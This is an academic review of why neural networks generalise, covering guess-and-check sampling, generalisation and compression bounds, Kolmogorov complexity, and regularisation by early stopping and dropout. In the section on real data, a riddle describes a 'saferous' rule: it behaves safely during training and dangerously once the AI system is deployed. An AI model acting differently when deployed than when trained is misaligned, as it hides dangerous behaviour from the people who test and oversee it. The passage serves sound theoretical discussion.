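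Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the agreement between SGD and guess-and-check to poor initial weights for SGD. They trained 2,000 LeNets with SGD on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and drew 2,000 more by guess-and-check. With initial weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess-and-check 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, which scales each layer's weights according to the layer's size, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess-and-check did not change, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not affect its classifications.

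Large initial weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the last training example is on the correct side of the boundary. The gradient then nearly vanishes, and SGD in effect stops with the boundary still close to the examples. Well-initialised SGD keeps moving the boundary away from them. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already fitted every training example. Further training improved the test accuracy of almost all of these networks.

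Defenders of the grouped comparison could say that the architecture determines how well a network with a given margin generalises, and SGD merely finds wide margins, but they would then give up the claim about volume, since networks with wide margins would be a small part of those that fit. Peleg and Hein also found that networks trained with SGD for one epoch had normalised losses similar to those of guessed networks, and still outperformed them at the same loss.

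### Counting networks instead of guessing them

Guess-and-check cannot handle many more than 32 examples, because a random labelling matches 32 yes-or-no labels about once in 4 billion tries. With ten classes and 600 examples, the chance is 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰.

In 2026 Yang and colleagues avoided guessing by adapting simulation methods from molecular physics, and they used larger training sets. According to Pakman and colleagues, in many of the models the weights with low training loss were most concentrated at a test performance that matched or beat that of well-tuned SGD. In one example the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough.

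Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement, and studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, which makes the number of possible networks finite. Their base model has 75,958 weights, and so 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ settings. For each pair of training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, they estimated g(A, Q), the number of settings with those accuracies, using a method from statistical physics called the Wang–Landau algorithm:

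1. Start with the same estimate of g for every pair.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1.
4. Raise the estimate of g for the pair where the walk now stands, and repeat.

A common pair soon gets a high estimate, so the walk moves on to rarer ones. Once it visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates are in the right proportion, and the procedure continues with smaller adjustments. The longest run took 645 hours.

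The test accuracy that the largest number of fitting networks share is, in effect, the result of guess-and-check. Pakman and colleagues compared it with gradient training on the full training set, using a version of Adam for binary weights. These are the test accuracies of the base model, in per cent; Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing:

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient |
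|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

On MNIST the gap fell from 30.2 points to 13.5, and on Fashion-MNIST from 27.1 to 9.1. The range of test accuracy among networks that fit the training data also narrowed as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that with little data the fitting networks vary greatly and SGD finds unusually good ones, while with more data a typical fitting network comes closer in accuracy to those SGD finds. This would reconcile the results of Peleg and Hein, who used at most 32 examples, with those of Yang and colleagues.

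The reconciliation is plausible, but these results only partly support it. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods improve. On MNIST, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so they fell further behind in relative terms. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. A deeper model on MNIST had a larger gap at 600 images (12.6 points) than at 300 (8.3). The gap did not close in any of the six combinations of model and dataset, and extending the trend to ordinary training sets would mean going from 600 images to 50,000 or more, and from binary weights to continuous ones.

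### Why more data should help a random draw

Theory gives some reason to expect the trend to continue. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved that a typical network that fits the training data generalises if a much narrower network could have produced the labels. Their result for deep networks requires weights from a discrete set of values, but Madhow and Wang (2026) extended it to continuous weights in *Deep lifts*.

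The proof compares two volumes. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d computes the true function, and the large network has width W and depth D. The large network can copy the small one by using w units per layer and keeping the rest switched off, with small incoming weights and strongly negative biases. A unit that always outputs zero can have any outgoing weights. With w = 10 and W = 1,000, a layer has a million weights, but only about 10,000 of them have to lie in a narrow range, so the copies occupy a substantial volume.

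Bad networks, on the other hand, rarely survive the training data. A network that is wrong on 1% of inputs fits 1,000 random examples with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and each further 1,000 examples lowers this by the same factor. The volume of bad networks that fit shrinks exponentially with the number of examples n, while the copies always fit. Once n is large enough, nearly all the fitting volume generalises. Madhow and Wang's bound on the error of a random fitting network is of order

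wdWD/n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. For a small network with w = 10 and d = 3 inside a large one with W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about 10 million weights. The bound can therefore be informative even when there are far fewer examples than weights. At 16 or 600 examples it gives no information, so it does not conflict with the poor results of random sampling there.

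The guarantee requires that some small network match the target closely. Its extension to wrong labels is weak. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound stops falling at around Wε, where W is the network's width, so for a network 1,000 units wide it guarantees nothing once about one label in 1,000 is wrong. Madhow and Wang call the learning rule unrealistic, but it is useful because whatever it achieves must come from the architecture.

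### Width and depth

The bound grows with the width W, so it cannot explain why wider networks often generalise better. Peleg and Hein tested the effect of width on a LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network. Widening them improved the test accuracy of SGD but barely changed the accuracy of guessed networks or the chance of guessing one that fits. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding depth lowered the accuracy of guessed networks, and the accuracy of SGD either fell too or stayed the same, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

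Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied the same question in matrix factorisation, where gradient descent from small initial weights tends towards low-rank solutions. They proved that guess-and-check generalises worse as the matrices get wider and better as the product gets deeper.

A 2-by-2 example shows how depth alone can produce a preference for low rank. Suppose the top row is (1, 2), the bottom left entry is 3, and the bottom right entry is unknown. If the true matrix has rank 1, the unknown entry is 6. Guess-and-check draws random matrices until their product fits the three known entries. In a product of two very wide random matrices, each entry is a sum of many independent terms. As the width grows, the entries become independent Gaussian numbers, so guess-and-check returns values scattered around zero for the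 fourth, whatever the other three are. In a product of many random matrices, however, the largest singular value outgrows the others, so the product comes close to rank 1. A deep product that fits the three known entries will therefore usually have a fourth entry near 6.

Depth helps here because the true matrix has the low rank that deep products favour, and nothing guarantees such a match for images. Other studies of random fitting networks disagree about both dimensions:

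| Study | Setting | Effect of more width | Effect of more depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Two-class images, grouped by loss | Better | Not reported |
| Peleg and Hein | Two-class images, all fitting networks | Little change | Worse |
| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorisation | Worse | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten-class images, binary weights | Slightly better in most cases | Mixed |

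The first two rows differ mainly because they group networks by loss differently. Peleg and Hein showed that the normalisation Chiang and colleagues used depends on the network's width. When they instead normalised by how fast the output changes with the input, guessed networks in the same loss group got worse as width increased.

### Volumes around trained networks

Sampling random weights until they behave like a trained language model is infeasible, but the probability of success can be estimated. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) did this for Pythia 31M, a small language model, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. Like Fan and colleagues, they measured how far the weights could move in many directions, but they stopped when the predictions changed noticeably rather than when the training loss rose. They estimated that a random initialisation has about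 a 1 in 10^(360,000,000) chance of landing in the region that behaves like the trained model. This does not refute the volume hypothesis, because the hypothesis concerns the relative sizes of regions and any single behaviour of a large model would be improbable.

To compare region sizes, Scherlis and Belrose trained two networks on CIFAR-10 and gave one an extra objective, to do badly on a set of held-out images. Both fitted the training data, but the one with the extra objective generalised worse, and by the end of training the region around its solution was smaller. This agrees with the hypothesis, although they say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. Volumes around a single solution are also not directly comparable with the counts by Pakman and colleagues, which cover all the networks that fit the data.

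Scherlis and Belrose reject the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which training samples weights exactly in proportion to their Bayesian posterior probability. Near a minimum, gradient descent shrinks the error in steep directions exponentially faster than in shallow ones, so the weights end up distributed differently from the posterior. They prefer a weaker form, in which the probability that training ends in a given low-loss region is proportional to the region's size under the initial distribution.

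They also suggest why Adam often generalises worse than SGD. If Adam partly corrects for the uneven way in which weights map to functions, it reduces the advantage that simple functions get from their larger volume. This fits the experiments in which SGD found a structure shared between tasks and Adam or Muon did not. It fits less well with the coloured-patch experiment, where Adam relied less than SGD on the simple but misleading feature. In both cases the optimisers trained the same architecture on the same data, so volume alone cannot explain the difference.

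## Why would a preference for simple hypotheses improve generalisation?

Random networks compute simple functions more often than complex ones, and gradient descent often favours small norms or low rank, but neither fact explains why a simple hypothesis should predict new cases better than a complex one that fits the same examples. The usual explanation starts from a theorem that gives each hypothesis its own margin of error.

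### The countable-hypothesis bound

Before seeing any data, choose a prior probability P(h) for every hypothesis h, so that the probabilities sum to at most 1. Suppose that the n training examples are independent draws and that the error on each one lies between 0 and 1. Then, as Wilson sets out, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n]

for every hypothesis at once. Test error here means the expected error on new examples from the same source. The term ln 1/P(h) is small for hypotheses that the prior favours and large for the others. The term ln 1/δ is the cost of confidence, which is only about 3 at 95%. Both matter less as n grows.

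The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the training error of a single hypothesis fixed in advance falls short of its true error by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Training picks its hypothesis after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover every hypothesis. The proof divides the permitted failure probability δ among the hypotheses, giving each hypothesis h a share P(h)δ. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to P(h)δ and solving for t gives the square root above. The shares add up to at most δ, so the whole guarantee fails with probability at most δ.

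Only a few hypotheses can have a large P(h), because the probabilities sum to at most 1. If one of those few fits the data well, luck is an unlikely explanation, but it becomes quite a likely one when the learner could have chosen from trillions of hypotheses.

### Simplicity measured in bits

The Kolmogorov complexity of a hypothesis, K(h), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, in some fixed programming language. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Setting P(h) = 2^(−K(h)) halves the prior probability for every extra bit, and ln 1/P(h) is then about 0.69 K(h). These probabilities sum to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another.

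No algorithm can compute K(h) in general. But the length of any program that computes h is an upper limit on K(h), which is enough for the generalisation bound. Wilson's method is to train a network with any optimiser, measure its training error, and use the size of its compressed file in place of K(h). The network's architecture and the script that loads it do not count towards this size, because they do not depend on the data.

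With 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, and 95% confidence, the largest possible gap between training and test error is as follows:

| What the bits describe | Bits | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis that compresses very well | 5,000 | 0.19 |
| A hypothesis that compresses less well | 50,000 | 0.59 |
| A list of 50,000 random labels in ten classes | 166,000 | 1.07 |
| The small Inception network, at 32 bits per weight | 52.8 million | 19.1 |

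An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bounds in the last two rows guarantee nothing. Researchers call such bounds vacuous. The third row is the random-label experiment. A network that fits every random label encodes the whole list of labels, so its description usually cannot be shorter than that list. A network that fits the true labels may compress much further. The bound can therefore distinguish the two cases, which capacity measures could not. For the small Inception, the bound is useful only if the network compresses to less than about a tenth of a bit per weight.

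### Bounds for trained networks

Networks can sometimes be compressed that far. Wilson reports that in 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues proved, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. By the formula above, a hypothesis that makes no training errors can be at most about 4,000 bits, or half a kilobyte, to get a guarantee that tight, and one that makes training errors must be shorter.

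Lotfi's group extended the approach to language models with more than 800 million weights in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They compressed only the difference between the learned weights and the random starting ones, since the starting weights do not depend on the data. Larger models gave better bounds, which they take as evidence that large models do more than repeat their training text.

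These guarantees count a whole document as one example, because the words in it depend on one another, and modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) note that the model therefore has to shrink more than a hundredfold to get a guarantee, which cripples its performance. Wilson, a co-author of both papers, argues that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals. That may be fair for image classifiers, but it is hard to reconcile with this judgement on language models.

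Finzi and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as an example. They ask how much the loss would change if every token were drawn again from the true distribution, given the same preceding text. Under the usual recipe for spending a fixed computing budget, a model sees about 20 tokens per weight, so even a few bits per weight make a modest total. They work through a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 3 bits per weight:

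- The main complexity term adds about 1.2 to the loss.
- A correction that limits the worst possible loss on a token adds about 0.5.
- Rounding the weights to 3 bits adds about 0.1.
- The variation in loss between tokens adds about 0.03.

The total gap is about 1.8, on top of a training loss of about 2, while guessing at random would give a loss of about 11. The bound is informative but loose. The model gives the correct token a typical probability of about 14% on its training text, and the bound guarantees about 2% on new tokens, compared with 0.002% for guessing.

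They then computed the bound for the Pythia family of language models and found that it improved with size. But its two largest terms did not shrink, because they depend on the number of bits per token, which was the same for every size. A second version of the bound uses the training curve to estimate how much information the model has absorbed. This estimate grows only as about the square root of the number of weights, so the gap should keep shrinking as models grow. For the models they tested, though, the second version was looser than the first.

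### Benign overfitting

A model overfits benignly when it can fit noise perfectly and still generalises well on structured data. Wilson argues that this needs no new theory, for three reasons. The first is that much simpler models do the same. One is the order-150 polynomial from the section on penalties. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, also reproduces the CIFAR-10 experiment with partly altered labels. It fits every training label, and its test accuracy falls steadily as more labels are altered.

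Wilson's second reason is the intuition that a flexible model with a preference for simplicity uses its flexibility only when fitting the data requires it. The third is that the bound above and the related PAC-Bayes bounds already describe this behaviour. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues proposed that any good measure of generalisation must give different values for natural and random labels, which the countable-hypothesis bound does.

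A linear model can fit noise with little harm to its predictions on new examples. Suppose one strong input is always 1 or −1, and 10,000 weak inputs are each 0.01 or −0.01 at random. The target depends only on the strong input, plus some noise. Gradient descent from zero on 100 examples reaches the smallest-norm weights that fit every example exactly, including its noise. Because the weak inputs of any two examples form nearly perpendicular vectors, the model can store one example's noise in the weights on the weak inputs and change its prediction for any other example by only about 1% of that noise. All 100 stored errors together shift a new prediction by about a tenth of the typical noise. Wilson credits Peter Bartlett and colleagues with a general analysis of this effect in 2020. With only about as many inputs as examples, the same memorising would make predictions much worse, producing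 the peak of the "double descent" curve that a later section describes.

The countable-hypothesis bound does not show that memorising wrong labels is harmless. Suppose that 10% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels are wrong at random. There are about 2^39,300 ways to choose the wrong labels, so a hypothesis that fits all of them usually needs at least 39,300 bits, which makes the bound on the gap between training and test error at least 0.52. In practice, the gap could be far smaller. Wilson's argument is strong for networks that fit clean labels but could have fitted noise. For networks that have memorised wrong labels, the bound rises, as it should, but it is a poor guide to how well they will do.

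### What the bound does not explain

The bound holds for any prior chosen in advance. Wilson presents this as a strength, because the prior need not be correct or even resemble the one that training follows, but critics see it as a weakness. Suppose someone gives half the prior probability to a function that labels every image by the roll of a ten-sided die. The bound correctly guarantees that this function's test error is within 0.006 of its training error, but both are about 90%. A small gap is useful only if the training error is small too. The prior must therefore give a high probability to some function that fits the data, and whether it does depends on what the world is like.

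Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a small hypothesis class doesn't help if nothing in it fits the data. Likewise, they argue that a learner with a soft preference over a universal class will always find a hypothesis that fits, but will overfit unless the preference happens to suit the problem.

The older capacity measures do not favour simple functions either. Suppose we take a class of yes-or-no classifiers, pick an arbitrary function, and reverse every classifier's answer on the inputs where that function says "yes". The new class may contain only bizarre rules, but it has the same VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity is also unchanged when the same function is added to every member of a class. The guarantee for linear models whose weights have a small norm therefore also applies to weights within the same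 distance of any other fixed point. Learning theory supports restricting the search to a small region, but the choice to centre that region on zero needs a separate justification.

The bound can certify a network after someone has trained and compressed it, but it also doesn't explain why training produced a compressible network. Finzi and colleagues say that, in their own results, the training curve is evidence that a model's complexity is low but doesn't explain why. Wilson also calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. One suggestion is that these solutions take up more of the space of weights as networks grow, but experiments on random networks have given conflicting results about the effect of width.

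So Wilson is right that benign overfitting does not contradict any established theorem. The explanation still depends on trained networks being compressible and on compressible hypotheses fitting real data, two facts that the theorem does not establish.

### Small weights and short programs

Two recent theorems relevant to the first of these facts connect the size of a network's weights to the simplicity of the function it computes.

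Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly, with as many repetitions and as much working memory as it needs. Such a network can run any program. Each weight must be a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to some maximum. For any function f that a program can compute, and any p of at least 1,

the smallest possible Σ|θⱼ|ᵖ ≈ δᵖ · K(f) / log₂ K(f),

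where the minimum covers all networks of this kind that compute f. With p = 2, the left side is the familiar L2 penalty. The ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) goes to infinity.

The proof works because every non-zero weight adds at least δᵖ to the sum, so a small sum means few non-zero weights. A program can describe such a network by listing the positions of its non-zero weights. Each position takes about log₂ of the number of non-zero weights in bits, which gives an upper bound on the program's length. For the other direction, Musat encodes a program in the positions of the non-zero entries of a large, mostly empty matrix, and adds a small circuit that reads and runs the program. Each non-zero weight then carries about log₂ K(f) bits.

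For a function whose shortest program has a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, but the matrix in the proof needs about 375,000. At a trillion bits, the matrix still needs about twice the number the formula gives. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a close match for networks of ordinary size.

Its other conditions are also demanding. It covers looped networks with fixed precision, while most networks in use have a fixed number of layers. It concerns the global minimum of the norm and does not show that gradient descent with weight decay reaches that minimum. Musat shows that if training did find the global optimum, with a penalty strength matched to the complexity of the task, the resulting network would compress the data nearly as well as the most probable hypothesis under the prior 2^(−K(f)).

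The link holds for the best network but not for random ones. Musat considered ever larger networks of this type with independently drawn weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare, and if it stays finite, almost no network ever produces any output. In ordinary networks, by contrast, random weights do favour simple functions.

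*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) reached a similar result for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. Jacot measures simplicity by circuit size, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to approximate a function to a given accuracy. Circuit size differs from program length when a short program runs for a long time, because a circuit needs a separate gate for every step.

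The matching measure of a network is a weighted L1 norm, in which a weight counts for more if the output is more sensitive to it. In a simplified form it is

Σⱼ |θⱼ| · ‖∂f/∂θⱼ‖.

If this sum R is small, a random procedure can reduce the network to about R²/ε² connections while changing the output by no more than about ε. The resulting sparse network can be converted into a small circuit. Conversely, a sequence of small circuits can be converted into a network for which a rigorous version of R is small. The two conversions do not match exactly, so minimising R guarantees only a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest possible. For example, if 1,000 gates are enough, the circuit could have up to about a million. Jacot suspects that part of this gap is real, because the norm also favours networks whose intermediate steps are smooth. Ordinary weight decay minimises a different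 quantity, and Ebtekar and colleagues point out that it is not yet clear whether practical optimisers minimise Jacot's.

### Is real data simple?

The second missing fact is that compressible hypotheses fit real data. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, by Micah Goldblum and colleagues, uses this fact to answer the no-free-lunch theorems. Those theorems assume that all labellings of the data are equally probable. If they were, almost no dataset would be compressible. Fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰ would have a description 100 bits shorter than the plain list. Real datasets compress easily, so the assumption must be badly wrong for them. The paper also finds that neural networks favour low complexity, and that larger language models do so more strongly. On this account, a single model can do well on images, text and tables because the data and the model share a preference for simple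 structure. Wilson adds that even a convolutional network designed for images has provable guarantees on tabular data.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the match exists but ask what the complexity is relative to. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and any prior can be read as a preference for simplicity in some language, one that gives short names to whatever the prior favours. They illustrate the difficulty with a riddle adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. They define "saferous" as "safe while condition E holds, and dangerous otherwise", where E holds throughout an AI system's training and stops holding once people use it. Safe and saferous responses are identical in training. The saferous rule is longer in English, but the safe rule would be longer in a language that has a basic word for "saferous" and none for "safe".

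Defenders reply with the invariance theorem. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another, given a compiler, so a hypothesis's complexity in the two languages differs by at most the length of the compiler. Wilson estimates this at no more than a few kilobytes, which is negligible next to the terabytes of data used to train language models but not for smaller problems. On CIFAR-10, one extra kilobyte raises the bound on the gap for the 5,000-bit hypothesis from 0.19 to 0.30.

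Past success does not settle which description language to use, because the no-free-lunch counting argument also applies to lessons drawn from past problems. The match between networks and real data is still useful in practice, including when applying the bound, but it is an empirical finding that the bound cannot prove.

Ebtekar and colleagues justify the preference for simplicity without claiming that the world is simple. They start from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that averages the predictions of all possible programs, giving a program of k bits a weight of about 2^(−k). Over any sequence of data, however long, its total loss exceeds that of a given 100-bit program by at most about 100 bits. They then let the programs consult everything the learner already has, such as software libraries and stored data. This largely removes the dependence on the choice of programming language,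 because a program can look up whichever language suits it. They prove that a rival can do much better than this method only if the rival's code already contains information about the data that the learner lacks. A learner cannot expect to invent such a rival, so it has no better option, though its predictions are not guaranteed to be right.

Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute, and its guarantee covers only the log loss, which lets a predictor hedge by giving probabilities. If the score is the number of mistakes, some sequences make the method wrong at every step, while a rule that always gives the same answer is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues cite early evidence that large networks roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, but they leave open whether the bias towards narrow networks that Buzaglo and colleagues proved for random weights extends to short programs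 in general.

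## What do dropout, data augmentation and early stopping favour?

Early stopping, dropout, data augmentation and label smoothing change the training procedure without adding an explicit penalty to the loss, so we have to work out which hypotheses they favour. For linear models, this takes a few lines of algebra, and the result is usually a penalty that depends on the data.

### Early stopping

Consider one direction in the space of weights, along which the training loss is ½c(w − w*)². Here w* is the value that fits the training data best and c is the curvature. Gradient descent from zero multiplies the remaining distance to w* by 1 − ηc at each step of size η. After t steps it has therefore recovered a share

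1 − (1 − ηc)ᵗ

of the full fit. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty, minimises ½c(w − w*)² + ½λw² and recovers a share c/(c + λ). With η = 0.1, t = 10 and λ = 1, the shares are:

| Curvature c | Early stopping | Ridge | λ at which ridge would match early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.833 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.651 | 0.500 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.99 |

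Both methods fit the steep directions well and leave the flat ones near zero. In linear regression, c is the average squared size of the training inputs along a direction. With n examples and label noise of variance σ², the best-fitting weight has variance σ²/(nc), so the data determine it most precisely where c is large. The variance is 500 times as large in the flattest direction of the table as in the steepest, so a full fit in the flattest direction would be mostly noise unless the true weight is large.

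Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved that the weights after t steps exactly minimise squared error plus a quadratic penalty, provided that ηc is below 1 in every direction. The penalty on a direction of curvature c is

c / ((1 − ηc)⁻ᵗ − 1),

which gives the last column of the table. It is heavier on flatter directions and fades as training goes on. No single λ matches early stopping in every direction, but λ = 1/(ηt) brings the two methods close. With that setting and very small steps, Ali and colleagues showed that the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times ridge's, whatever the inputs. The share that early stopping leaves unfitted is never larger than ridge's. The share that it fits, which lets in the noise, is at most 1.3 times ridge's, and squaring 1.3 gives 1.69.

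Whether early stopping or an L2 penalty does better depends on where the true signal lies. If the true weights are random and equally spread over all directions, an L2 penalty of the right strength matches their prior, and no method has a lower average error. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (Stark and Steinberger, 2025) proves that in this case early stopping never quite reaches the error of the best L2 penalty, except in trivial cases. The bound from Ali and colleagues limits the gap to 22% when both methods are optimally tuned. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and 500 examples, the error of plain gradient descent fell and then rose. With the best L2 penalty added, it fell throughout, so stopping early had no benefit. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) likewise finds that early stopping helps a model with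 an L2 penalty only while the penalty is weaker than its optimum.

Early stopping can beat ridge by a wide margin when the signal lies mostly in the steep directions. In the table, ten steps leave 0.1% of the steepest direction unfitted and recover only 1% of the flattest. To fit the steepest direction as closely, ridge would need a λ of 0.005, and it would then recover 67% of the flattest direction, including its noise. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, proved a general version of this for data generated by a linear model with noise. The excess error of early-stopped gradient descent is at most a constant factor times ridge's, and on some problems it falls much faster as the data grow, even if ridge has its best penalty. This is compatible with Stark and Steinberger's result, because early stopping can meet that bound and still do slightly worse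 than ridge on every problem where the signal is spread evenly.

For classifiers, stopping early also keeps the weights finite, so the predicted probabilities do not all tend to 0 or 1. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied data with noisy labels, where the correct probabilities are well away from 0 and 1, in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. Early-stopped predictions approach the correct probabilities as the data grow, while the test loss of fully trained weights is infinite. For a broad class of these problems, any classifier that fits every label needs exponentially many examples to come close to the best error rate, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. The stopping time in the proofs is chosen using the true weights, so the results describe the best possible stopping rule. These results are compatible with the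 CIFAR-10 run of Soudry and colleagues, in which test error kept falling long after the validation loss began to rise, because the theorem concerns labels that are often wrong.

The preference also depends on the optimiser. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) extends the comparison to mirror descent, a family of methods that differ in how they measure distance between weights, and finds that each method corresponds to a different penalty.

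In a deep network the curvature changes as the weights move, so the formula no longer holds. In the two-layer linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, with the starting values used there, stopping at time 2τ leaves a pattern of strength 10 fully learned and a pattern of strength 1 at about 0.005% of its final size. This preference for strong patterns comes from the second layer. The inputs are uncorrelated, so a single-layer network would have the same curvature in every direction, and stopping early would shrink both patterns by the same proportion.

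### Dropout in a linear model

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012. At each training step it sets each unit to zero with probability q and divides the surviving units by 1 − q, which keeps the average value of each unit the same. At test time the network uses all its units.

In linear regression with dropout on the inputs, the prediction is a random number whose mean is the ordinary prediction w·x. The average of a squared error equals the squared error of the mean plus the variance. Each term wⱼxⱼ has variance wⱼ²xⱼ² · q/(1 − q), so the average loss on one example is

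(y − w·x)² + (q/(1 − q)) Σⱼ xⱼ²wⱼ².

This is an L2 penalty in which the penalty on each weight is multiplied by the squared size of its input. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) describes it as ridge regression on inputs that have been rescaled to the same size.

Dropout favours hypotheses that spread a prediction over many inputs. In the two-weight example, with input (1, 2) and target 5, dropout at q = 0.5 adds the penalty w₁² + 4w₂², which is the sum of the squared contributions of the two inputs to the prediction. The solution therefore splits the prediction evenly between them, with weights (1.67, 0.83) and a contribution of 1.67 from each input. As q approaches zero, the solution approaches (2.5, 1.25), which fits the example perfectly and predicts 2.5 at the new input (1, 0). The solutions under weak L2 and L1 penalties predicted 1 and 0 there.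 Recording the first input in millimetres does not change dropout's predictions, because the penalty depends on contributions, not units.

For a classifier with two classes, the penalty also depends on confidence. If pᵢ is the predicted probability of the first class on example i, Wager and colleagues' approximation is

½ · (q/(1 − q)) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ²wⱼ².

The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) in the dropout penalty is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.05 when it is 95% sure. An input that is zero on an example adds nothing to the penalty for that example. A large weight on a rare word therefore adds little to the penalty if the model is confident about the few documents that contain the word. L2 would penalise that weight as heavily as any other of the same size.

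Wager and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 50 useful inputs, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless inputs that were always active. They put the inputs on the same scale so that any gain would come from the confidence factor. With 75 training examples, the model trained with dropout correctly classified 73% of the test examples that had an active useful input, compared with 66% for the model trained with L2. Over all test examples, accuracy was 55% with dropout and 53% with L2. Because the formula does not contain the labels, they could also estimate the penalty from unlabelled documents.

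### Dropout in deep networks

*The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) separates dropout's effect on the average loss, which also occurs in linear models, from the noise it adds to each gradient step in deep networks. To isolate the noise, the researchers averaged the loss over k random choices of dropped units before each update, which divides the variance of the dropout noise by k without changing the average loss. On two small text datasets, the networks became clearly worse at predicting the next word as k increased. With k = 4, adding artificial noise to replace the noise lost by averaging brought performance back to that of ordinary dropout.

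They then derived a formula for each effect. The penalty is large when the output depends strongly on very active hidden units, and it gives most weight to output words that the model considers plausible but uncertain. It generalises the formula for linear classifiers. The noise formula uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden units. The table gives results for an LSTM, an older recurrent type of language model, on a text collection of about 890,000 tokens. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that the model is choosing between, so lower is better:

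| Training method | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| L2 penalty, tuned | 112.04 |
| Derived penalty alone | 84.52 |
| Derived penalty and derived noise | 72.99 |
| Ordinary dropout | 73.76 |

The two formulas together can replace dropout, while an L2 penalty performs far worse. A version of the derived penalty that treated all output words alike reached a perplexity of only 108.76, so the weighting by uncertainty matters. The noise matters less with more data. On 103 million tokens, a transformer reached a perplexity of 23.39 with ordinary dropout and 23.14 with k = 4, so removing most of the noise did no harm.

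Dropout also changes what the hidden units learn. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, solved a model in which a two-layer network learns from noisy labels produced by a second, fixed network. When two hidden units learn the same useful pattern, each also picks up some noise. If their noise is independent, it partly cancels when the network adds the units together. Without dropout, the units learn from the same examples and pick up similar noise. With dropout, each unit trains without the other on some steps, so their noise is less correlated. Each unit learns the pattern less well because it receives fewer updates, but in the paper's example the total error is lower. The best dropout rate increases with the label noise and is close to zero when the labels are clean.

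Too much dropout stops units from specialising. When the fixed network has several units, a network trained without dropout eventually learns to match each of them with a separate unit. Above a critical dropout rate, every trained unit remains a blend of all the fixed network's units. These results assume a fresh example at every step and fixed output weights, so they don't show how dropout affects memorisation of a finite training set.

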